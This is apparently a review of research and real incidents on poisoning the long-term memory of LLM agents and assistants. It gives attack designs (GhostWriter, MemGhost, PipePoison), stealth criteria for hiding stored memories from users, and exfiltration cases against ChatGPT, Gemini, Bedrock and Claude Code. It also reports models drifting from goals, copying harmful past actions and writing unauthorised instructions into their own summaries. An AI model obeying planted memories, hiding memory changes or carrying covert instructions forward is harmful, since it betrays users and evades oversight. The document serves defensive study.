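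| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

OpenClaw, as tested, could not write skills, so the last row applies only to HERMES.

The false records test MemoryGraft's idea without the code. Both agents stored them more often than they stored false facts. HERMES then used 35% of the stored records, compared with 86% or 93% of the stored commands. This is consistent with agents treating a record only as evidence but a command as something to obey, although the pattern is much less clear in OpenClaw.

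The results differ more between the two agents than between most pairs of attacks. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to run a search. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write to memory and retrieve from it more readily are easier to exploit. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two agents that differ in several ways at once. If it is true, it is a problem for developers, because the same habits make an agent better at long tasks.

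Both agents ran on one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the rates may not carry over to stronger models. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of through a tool. The label may have made the agents more careful than they would be in ordinary use.

### False memories about the user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies "sleeper" memory poisoning in a stronger set of models. The attacker controls a document that the user asks an assistant to read, such as a web page or a shared file. Reading it leads the assistant to store an invented fact about the user, such as a favourite brand or a place where the user supposedly wants files uploaded. The fact stays unused until a related request comes up.

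The researchers paired 700 documents with false memories. Of these, 500 aimed to change what the assistant says in conversation and 200 aimed to change what an agent does. The table gives the share of each that the models stored when they controlled their own memory. The last column gives the share of later, related tasks in which the agent acted on a false memory once it was in the context window:

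| Model | Stored: conversation | Stored: actions | Acted on, if retrieved: actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Sonnet 4.6's results show why a single success rate would mislead. The model almost never stored a false memory meant to change its actions, but it acted on 60% of such memories when they were already there. Nearly all of its protection is at the first stage, when memories are stored, so it would do little for a user whose memory somebody had poisoned by another route. Because Sonnet 4.6 stored too few memories to measure what happened next, Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately.

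Retrieval depended on the subject. For the action memories, the system retrieved 94% to 98% when the later request was related and 13% to 18% when it was not. With all three stages combined, the attack succeeded on 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and on 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks. On unrelated requests it succeeded at most 5% of the time. (The paper's introduction describes the range of 60% to 89% as a retrieval rate, but it is the rate in the last column.)

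The software around the model also affects how many false memories get stored. Every model's system stored fewer when a separate program, instead of the assistant, decided what to remember. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer when the researchers ran it with document formats and memory tools modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. In a small manual check on consumer websites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers chose those cases from attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that the attack can work on real products but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

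### A single email

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) limited the attacker to sending one email or calendar invitation. In one example of their GhostWriter attack, the attacker writes in an email that a colleague's address has changed. The office assistant stores the new address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker.

The experiment covered 16 scenarios, run five times each, on five memory systems and four models. The systems stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

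The 98% is unsurprising, because most of these systems store nearly everything they receive. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before saving it, ever lost the planted part. Torres and colleagues describe the 60% as the rate after retrieval. If it leaves out failed retrievals, the rate for the whole attack is lower. Retrieval averaged around 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but fell as low as 57% with the other two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

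All four models are small or inexpensive, and each store held only five simulated working days. But a weak model doesn't always make an attack look stronger. Llama had the lowest rates, and with the memory system MemoryOS this was partly because it struggled to carry out the user's request.

ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks and reuses them as examples, was the least affected system, with rates from 28% to 63%. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats a memory as an earlier example rather than an established fact. GhostWriter mostly plants facts and instructions, so it may work less well on a memory built to store examples.

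Stored text also had to be retrieved to affect later sessions. In the researchers' tests, the systems stored ordinary prompt injections about as often as GhostWriter's emails, but the injections affected later sessions in at most 16.7% of cases. The agent seldom retrieved them because nothing in them resembled what the user would later ask.

### Keeping the user from noticing

If an agent tells the user "I've saved your colleague's new address", the user can object. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, didn't reveal this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. Their attack, MemGhost, uses a model trained to write the email that carries the attack. The attacker practises on an imitation of the agent, then has one attempt at the real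 agent, with no feedback.

The test agents read real inboxes in which one malicious email sat among harmless ones. They did so either on a schedule, with nobody watching, or because the user had just asked. GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's kit for building agents. The rates are shares of 56 cases:

| Model | Inbox check | Stored | Not revealed | Changed later behaviour | All three |
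|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Scheduled | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | User asked | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scheduled | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User asked | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | User asked | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 stored almost every false memory. It looks safest in the last column only because it tends to include its reasoning in its replies, which would not help a user who skimmed them. Five hand-written attacks never got GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 to store a memory, so these models do resist crude attempts.

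Zhang and colleagues' test cases favoured the attack. They inserted each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that made it misbehave. This is a reasonable way to study how a memory gets in, but it excludes memories that would not have caused misbehaviour once stored. Counting the 92 discarded memories as failures lowers the 87.5% success rate for GPT-5.4 to roughly 47%.

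An attack counts as a full success only if the user could not have noticed it, so a low success rate can also hide false memories that remain stored. When the user's request told OpenClaw to report what it had checked and done, the full attack succeeded in only 1.8% of cases. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory still changed its later behaviour in 48.2%. The report helps only if the user reads it and deletes the memory.

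### The same attacks on a fuller store

Most of these tests used stores with little in them. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, loaded 1,000 harmless memories first, including the correct answers to the test questions. They then ran versions of the earlier attacks, along with their own, PipePoison, on agents using GPT-5.4. These are the results for Mem0 with LangGraph, a framework for building agents:

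| Attack | Stored | Retrieved | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 59% | 92% | 51% |
| Sleeper | 34% | 83% | 31% |
| GhostWriter | 35% | 71% | 29% |
| PipePoison | 76% | 99% | 73% |

The second column includes more attacks than the first because Zang and colleagues count a retrieval even if the stored memory has lost its malicious part. The last column covers every step of the attack.

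The older attacks did much worse here than in their original papers, and the fuller memory store may be only part of the reason. Zang and colleagues adapted the attacks themselves, used different tasks and were promoting a rival method of their own. They also delivered MINJA through outside content, although it was designed for an attacker who talks to the agent as a user.

The researchers also found that the stages interfere with one another. Across four attacks and four memory systems, rewording the planted text to make it easier to find lowered the share that the systems stored from 59.4% to 47.3%. The agent's rewriting then removed some of the cues that the search relied on. The retrieval rate was 93.1% when the researchers put the original text in the store and 77.9% when the memory system had written its own version. At the expense company, an attacker might add words like "hotel" and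 "taxi" to the false rule so that it matches future claims, but the agent might drop those words when it summarises.

PipePoison revises the text to target whichever stage is currently failing. Across 12 combinations of memory system and framework, it changed the agent's behaviour in 73.4% of cases on average. Agents without the poison produced the attacker's chosen outcome 0.35% of the time. The attack still worked when the agent's memory also held a thousand unpoisoned memories, some of them containing the right answer.

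## How stored poison is recalled, acted on and copied

Having many harmless memories does little to protect an agent if its search keeps returning the poisoned one. Whether it does depends on how the system selects memories to put back in the context window, and the harm depends on what the agent does with them.

### How old cases become examples

Systems that search by embedding usually compare two texts by the angle between their embeddings. If e(q) is the embedding of the new request and e(r) that of a stored record, their similarity is

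s(q, r) = e(q)·e(r) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(r)‖)

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and about 0 if the texts have little in common. The system returns the k records with the highest scores.

Suppose a new claim for a field-travel hotel has a similarity score of 0.9 with each of four old approvals without receipts, and 0.7 with a note saying that receipts are compulsory. If the agent retrieves the four highest-scoring records (k = 4), it reads the approvals but not the note. The score measures only how closely a record's subject matches the claim, regardless of who wrote the record or whether it is true, so a false record on the same subject ranks above a true one on a related subject.

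If the retrieved records are past cases, they act as a few-shot prompt that nobody wrote. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how three agents, run mostly on GPT-4o-mini, use such prompts. EHRAgent retrieved four past cases for each question about hospital records, a driving agent retrieved one, and an agent that classified network attacks retrieved three.

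Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern they call experience-following. The pattern alone is weak evidence that the agent copies its records, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. But they also replaced the driving agent's own answers in the retrieved cases with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so the mistakes in its records had been making it worse. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap between its performance with its own answers and with correct ones grew over time, because each copied mistake became another record to copy.

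They compared four policies on what to store, measuring the share of tasks that each agent got right:

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

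Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though only slightly for network attacks. The judging model helped a lot with hospital records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with a frozen memory. The best policy relied on the correct answers, which an agent doesn't have in real use. If the expense agent wrongly approves one hotel claim without a receipt, it will find that approval when the next hotel claim arrives and will probably repeat it.

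### One poisoned tool result

Those agents went wrong by accident, but in *MemoryDojo*, the November 2026 benchmark, Yang and colleagues planted the poison deliberately and followed it through later sessions. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that one agent carries out in separate sessions with a shared memory. The tasks come from four settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. In 93 trajectories every task comes from the same setting, and in 31 the settings are mixed. The other 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long history of ordinary conversation.

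The attacker's single addition to a tool result normally comes in the first session. Each setting has its own attack goal, such as sending $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel. A later task counts as affected if the agent carries out that goal during it, when the poison can reach the agent only through memory. The first two steps of the earlier chain (stored, retrieved, acted on) merge into one here:

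share of later tasks affected = share in which the agent retrieves poison × share of those in which it acts on it

For Mem0 this is 56.70% × 13.93%, or about 7.9%. For A-MEM it is 89.84% × 23.39%, or about 21%. These are the results for all five memory systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent and tasks from a single setting:

| Memory system | Poison stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
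|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

With every system except Mem0, the agent acted on retrieved poison 23% to 24% of the time. The differences among those four systems therefore come almost entirely from how often each retrieved it.

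Mem0 and Graphiti had about the same share of affected tasks, but for different reasons. Graphiti nearly always stored the poison but seldom returned it. Mem0 stored it in only about six out of ten trajectories, but when it did, it seems to have returned it in more than nine out of ten later tasks. That last figure is a rough estimate (56.7 divided by 60.8) that ignores differences in trajectory length.

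Letta's affected tasks were concentrated in a few trajectories, so poison that worked once in Letta probably worked repeatedly. Graphiti had half as many affected tasks, spread over more trajectories.

All these agents acted on retrieved poison much less often than the agents Pulipaka and colleagues tested, probably because the later tasks in that study were chosen to relate to the false memory. Many *MemoryDojo* tasks were chores that gave the agent no reason to do what the attacker wanted.

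The wording of the poison also mattered. Yang and colleagues had a second model revise it for each memory system, using a separate set of practice tasks. The share of later tasks affected rose to 46.3% for Letta and 44.0% for A-MEM, but only to 9.3% for Graphiti. In Letta, retrieval rose by 7 percentage points, while the share of retrievals in which the agent acted on the poison rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. The revised poison also worked with three other models, although the ranking of the memory systems changed. Graphiti ranked last with all three models. With GPT-5.4-mini, it returned the poison in 38.1% of later tasks, but the agent carried out the attack in only 0.3%.

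### Why the memory systems differ

Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only relations from the graph. In one banking trajectory, the store contained the poison word for word, but the relations returned by the search omitted it. An audit of the store would therefore have found an attack that never reached the agent.

A-MEM's notes can contain much of the original session, including the poison. Memora extracts facts but can also follow a link from a fact to the session it came from. In one case, a harmless fact matched the request, and its link brought back the poisoned session. Mem0 keeps only short facts, which probably explains why it stored the poison less often.

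Letta is unusual in keeping a small core memory that the agent sees in every session, so poison stored there doesn't have to match the request to reach the agent. In trajectories that mixed the four settings, the attack faded over time in the other four systems, but in Letta it still affected around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the poison arrived.

In the mixed trajectories, poison aimed at one setting also affected tasks in others. With A-MEM, it affected 22.3% of later tasks in the targeted setting and 3.5% of those elsewhere. The agent retrieved poison in 82% of the related tasks and 66% of the unrelated ones, but the gap was wider in how often it acted on what it retrieved. It acted on 27% of the poison it retrieved for related tasks and 5% for unrelated ones.

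### How new records copy the poison

Planted poison can cause the same loop as an accidental false rule. Once the expense agent has paid a claim because of a planted rule, a later search can return both the rule and the record of that payment.

*MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved memories out of what it writes at the end of a session, so the agent doesn't copy the poison merely by reading it. A copy forms when the poison shows up in the agent's own words or actions, or when the memory system rewrites an older entry to include it. Yang and colleagues classified each retrieval of poison by whether it contained the original, a copy or both. Adding up the retrievals with at least one copy gives these shares, before and after the second model revised the poison:

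| Memory system | Retrievals with a copy: before | After | Acted on, if retrieved: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 39.7% | 62.8% | 23.4% | 47.1% |
| Memora | 37.7% | 52.3% | 23.7% | 32.1% |
| Letta | 22.7% | 53.5% | 23.6% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.9% | 46.1% | 13.9% | 29.3% |
| Graphiti | 18.2% | 37.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |

Copies and successful attacks increased together in every system, and both increased most in Letta. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned memories may together make a false instruction look like an established requirement. That is plausible, but successful attacks could also cause the increase in copies, because the more often an agent acts on poison, the more copies it leaves.

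The figures from before the revision suggest that copies alone don't have a large effect. A-MEM's retrievals included a copy more than twice as often as Graphiti's, yet the agent acted on the poison equally often with both. *MemoryDojo* didn't test the same poison with and without its copies, which would be a proper test of their effect.

For ordinary mistakes, *More Memory, Worse Agents* comes closer to such a test. Wang and colleagues had agents write themselves guidance for a task and then either discard it or store it for later tasks. Discarding it gave better results in all four comparisons. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. The guidance could help with the task it was written for but still hurt performance as it accumulated.

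### How a long history weakens the poison

In the last group of trajectories, the agent's memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, or roughly 500 messages, when the poison arrived. This is how they compare with the same mixed tasks without that history:

| Memory system | Retrieved: no history | Long history | Later tasks affected: no history | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
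| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The systems stored the poison about as often as before, but the history made it harder to retrieve because it now competed with other memories in the search. With A-MEM and Memora, when the agent did retrieve the poison, it acted on it around 12% of the time, roughly as often as before.

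Letta went from the most affected system to the only unaffected one. Yang and colleagues think the earlier conversations influenced what the system promoted to its core memory, so the poison rarely became a permanent part of it. Letta's results also changed the most when they planted the revised poison halfway through a single-setting trajectory instead of at the start. Its share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose from 21.0% to 25.0%.

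Even a diluted attack can succeed over many tasks. In Memora, it affected 5.3% of tasks but 45.2% of trajectories at least once, because trajectories averaged about 22 tasks. An expense agent might handle that many claims in a morning. But the test conversations were about everyday matters such as which documentaries to watch, and thousands of genuine hotel claims would probably compete with a false one much more directly.

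### Do more records act like more shots?

A growing pile of false records may act like a many-shot prompt that the agent assembles over several months. Research on document libraries gives this idea some support. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes an attack that planted one, three or five false passages per question. One passage was enough for the system to cite the poison in every answer, so adding more could hardly improve retrieval. But with more passages, the poison's share of the cited references rose from about 22% to 42%, and the attack succeeded more often. The correct passages were still there, but the false ones outweighed them more easily.

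*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that an attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three memories and 38% when it retrieved ten.

The main argument against the comparison is that a many-shot prompt puts every example in the context window, while a memory search returns only a few. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a single false rule reached about 85% of prompts. As more were added, the average number of false rules per prompt levelled off at 2.65, when they made up only 7.7% of the knowledge base. Adding more had little effect because false rules already filled most of the available places in each prompt.

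In the earlier invented example of the power law, four examples gave the unwanted answer a probability of 0.7%, and a hundred gave it 37%. If the same law applied to memory, an agent that stored a hundred false records but retrieved only four at a time would still give the unwanted answer with a probability of 0.7%.

Retrieving more records doesn't necessarily help the attacker. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes that if the amount of poison is fixed, a longer list of results brings in harmless documents that may dilute it. Retrieving too many results can also make useful memories less effective. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), an agent's score on a question-answering benchmark rose from 37.8% to as much as 52.4% as it learned from up to 1,000 tasks. The score fell when the agent read five or ten memories at a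 time.

A bigger store can therefore help even when a longer prompt does not. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest why. As their agents' memories grew, the retrieved cases resembled the new tasks more closely, and the agents followed those cases more closely. The driving agent saw only one case at a time, even as its memory grew. False records may become more influential in the same way, since a larger collection is more likely to contain one that fits the next claim exactly, but this is an inference.

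Summaries are a second way for many earlier sessions to influence a decision despite the retrieval limit. In *The Memory Trap*, harm generally rose with the number of earlier sessions, even though the agent carried only one note between them. The extra sessions must have had their effect through the note's contents. If the expense agent condenses a hundred approvals into "never needs a receipt", all hundred affect the next decision through one line of text.

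The limit itself could also loosen. Text memories can take up hundreds of tokens each, so retrieving dozens of them can add thousands of tokens to the prompt. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) compresses each memory to the equivalent of eight tokens and retrieves up to 50 at once. Agents that work this way would come closer to many-shot prompting, though the study didn't test poisoned memories.

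Nobody has yet shown that the effect of poisoned memories follows a power law in the number of planted records. *FLEX* (2025) reports a power law for useful experience, with accuracy on training tasks rising from 81.2% to 94.2% as a library grew from 1,001 to 1,904 items. The library less than doubled in size, which is a very short range for telling a power law from other curves. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* only hypothesizes a scaling law for memory. *MemoryDojo* plants its poison once per trajectory, so it can't show how the effect changes with the number of planted records.

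On this evidence, a few retrieved cases probably work like a few-shot prompt. Results from many-shot prompts apply poorly to stored memory unless many cases enter the context window together.

### The agent's own actions as examples

In a long session, everything the agent has done stays in the context window until compaction, so when the expense agent reaches its fiftieth claim of the day, it can see its 49 earlier decisions.

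In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones. The models had to look up a number for each word they received and keep a running total. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate when long histories were correct, but their size did not protect them from the effect of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

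*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that mistakes in earlier turns could mislead models even on problems where they had started out confident.

An agent's past actions can also make it drift from its goal. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), agents managing a share portfolio had to pursue profit for a while and then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they failed to switch back. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift, so length alone was not the main cause. But when the agents' earlier responses were replaced with nonsense, they drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own history, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

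Newer models resist drift better on their own. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the portfolio experiment and found almost no drift in recent models over 30 steps, despite messages urging them to change course. But when the models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

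Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps of the agent's own work. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually adopted it. If a company tightened its receipt policy mid-session, an agent could likewise keep following the old one.

The number of earlier actions needed to influence an agent varies widely. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a history of three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam paper, and asked them to choose the next step. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one in 76% of scenarios. When the prompt also required consistency with past behaviour, the first three models chose harmful actions in 91% to 98% of scenarios.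 The instruction had little effect when the history was harmless, so the change required both the instruction and the harmful history.

With that instruction in place, one harmful action in the history raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 4% to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one, then rose to 76% after two. The models ran with reasoning switched off wherever the provider allowed it. Reasoning helped in the other experiments, so the same models might do better in normal use. However, an agent instructed to follow past cases may already be under similar pressure to stay consistent.

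Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from the context window reduced the effect of past errors. Starting a new session does the same for the expense agent, until its memory search retrieves some of the old approvals.

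## Memory poisoning in deployed products

Researchers have poisoned the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Code and a chatbot built on Amazon's cloud, which shows that these attacks can work on real products. Dozens of companies have also tried to plant memories in people's AI assistants, mostly to promote themselves. Neither the research nor the companies' attempts show how often memory poisoning causes harm.

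### ChatGPT

When OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in 2024, it turned the feature on by default. Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a stranger could plant memories in a user's account. His post *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes. A Google document that came up in a chat could add false memories, and so could an uploaded image. Web pages were harder to use and worked only a few times. A single attack could plant dozens of memories, and another could delete all the real ones.

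The user only had to ask ChatGPT to look at the content. A "Memory updated" notice appeared above the reply, so an attentive user could have noticed the change. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

A month later Rehberger sent OpenAI a more harmful version. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made the macOS app send the attacker everything the user typed and every reply. Rehberger had reported the underlying leak in April 2023, and OpenAI partly fixed it that December, but only in the web version. Memory made the leak much worse because a single visit to a web page now exposed all later conversations, whereas previously the attacker needed hostile text in each one they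 wanted to read.

OpenAI closed the leak in the macOS app in September 2024, but websites and documents could still write to memory. Later work found the same weakness in ChatGPT. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file planted an instruction that made ChatGPT leak data before answering each question. Tenable's *HackedGPT* also lists persistence among seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

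### Gemini and Copilot

Google's Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, including its memory, while processing untrusted content, a precaution OpenAI had not consistently applied. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes how Rehberger still planted memories, using a document whose hidden instructions took effect only when the user next replied. Gemini then treated saving them as the user's request.

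The stored memories were false facts about the user, including an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. When Rehberger later asked Gemini about the user's age, it relied on the planted memory. For the attack to work, the user had to upload the document, ask for a summary and then give an ordinary reply such as "yes". Delayed commands like this also usually reached memory in Dash and colleagues' tests, so Gemini was probably not unusual.

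Google rated the problem as low likelihood and low impact, though it left open whether the product team would fix it. The rating has some basis, because Gemini notified users whenever it saved a memory and linked to the full list. The attack also needed a reply from the user, but that is a weak safeguard in a product designed for conversation, and Rehberger points out the effect on one person could still be serious.

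Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, had related problems. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a case study that draws on reports from Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. Its scenario is hypothetical but based on patterns from real research. A shared document contains hidden instructions that do nothing at first. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers them, and the assistant stores a memory that passes the user's schedule to an attacker. Copilot now checks content before saving it and records each memory update in the organisation's audit logs.

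### A summary that carried the attack

Rehberger's attacks got an assistant to call its memory tool. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead poisoned a memory that the agent writes automatically. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes the attack, on a travel chatbot that Unit 42 built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation. The service can keep these summaries for up to a year and adds them to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

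The user gave the chatbot a link to a travel guide that contained hidden text. The chatbot answered normally because the hidden text was aimed at the summariser. The summary then listed the attacker's instructions as one of the session's goals. Amazon's default template includes an instruction to the summariser never to forget any detail of the conversation, which probably made this more likely.

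When the user booked a trip several days later, the chatbot made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server without telling the user. The user's only mistake was submitting the link, which an attacker would have to persuade them to do.

Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in Bedrock. It ran the test with Amazon's optional protection, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off, and Amazon replied that such attacks are easy to prevent with it on. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack, but it reports no success rate with or without them. The demonstration matters only if developers leave their agents as minimally protected as the one Unit 42 tested.

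In April 2026, Unit 42 reported a problem in AgentCore, Amazon's newer platform for agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, the starter toolkit created permissions that let any agent in an account read and poison every other agent's memory. Amazon responded that nobody should use these permissions in a production system, but developers do sometimes keep unsafe defaults. Early laboratory attacks such as AgentPoison assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory store. That assumption seems more plausible if one compromised agent can write to all the others' memories.

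### Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco poisoned the notes files of Claude Code. The user asked the agent to set up a project from an untrusted source. Claude Code offered to install the software packages it needed, and the user approved. One package contained a script that rewrote the memory files of every project on the computer and changed the agent's global settings. (Cisco called the vulnerability MemoryTrap, but it has no connection with *The Memory Trap*, the study by Liang and colleagues.)

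The planted notes described insecure practices as project requirements. When someone asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives access to an online service, the agent recommended putting it directly in the shared source code and gave no warning. The poisoned notes survived restarts and affected unrelated projects, so deleting the original project would not have removed them.

Anthropic removed memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, and any script the user runs, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a reasonable position on how the attack gets in, because malicious packages are an old problem and a script that can rewrite memory files can do plenty of other damage. Poisoned memories are still unusual because the agent keeps giving bad advice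 that looks like the developer's own policy.

The fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic limited what a poisoned memory could do but did not stop false memories from being stored. OpenAI blocked one way for data to leave the app, and Anthropic gave memories less authority.

### Companies that want to be remembered

The best evidence of memory poisoning in ordinary use comes from marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source, and the visitor may never read the second part.

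The click submits the instruction as the user's own message, whereas in most indirect prompt injection the assistant finds the instruction in somebody else's document. A provenance record that listed only who sent each message would therefore attribute the memory to the user.

Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies spanned more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. All were real businesses, and none appeared to be a criminal operation. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. Free tools made the buttons easy to add, and the makers of these tools advertised them as a way to get more recommendations from AI.

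The figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or whether any recommendation changed. It showed one assistant listing a fictional website as a trusted source after a click, but found that results varied between assistants and over time. Some earlier behaviour in Copilot no longer occurred. Its account of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract based on a poisoned recommendation is an invented example.

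Microsoft's data are consistent with very different numbers of people getting biased answers, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 people receive a link meant to plant a memory in their assistant, and 5% click it. Suppose also that the assistant saves the memory half the time, 40% of those users later ask a related question, and the assistant follows the memory in half of these cases. Five people then get a biased answer. Doubling all four rates raises the number to 80.

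The total number of prompts is also uncertain. Microsoft looked at links in email, so it would have missed buttons that people found only on websites. It also did not say how many AI-related links it reviewed, so nobody can tell what share the 50 prompts represent. Thirty-one companies are enough to show that the technique is not limited to one marketer, but Microsoft's view that it is already widespread seems strong.

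### The second half of 2026

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case from these months in which an outsider poisoned a deployed assistant's memory and harmed its user. Forcepoint, another security company, drew attention in August with a report on false vendors, support contacts and security rules that agents could pick up from web pages. But TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the report as a threat model, an account of how an attack might work. Quasa's *AI Agents Can Retain Poisoned Web Claims for Months* (2026) found no evidence of widespread commercial exploitation, though Quasa is a minor outlet. In November, O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) still presented memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about.

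The closest confirmed case to memory poisoning in a deployed product occurred during training and involved no attacker. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that 27 summaries in one training run of an unreleased model resembled jailbreaks, and that at least one of the false instructions changed behaviour. The case shows that a summary can carry a harmful instruction forward outside an experiment designed to produce one.

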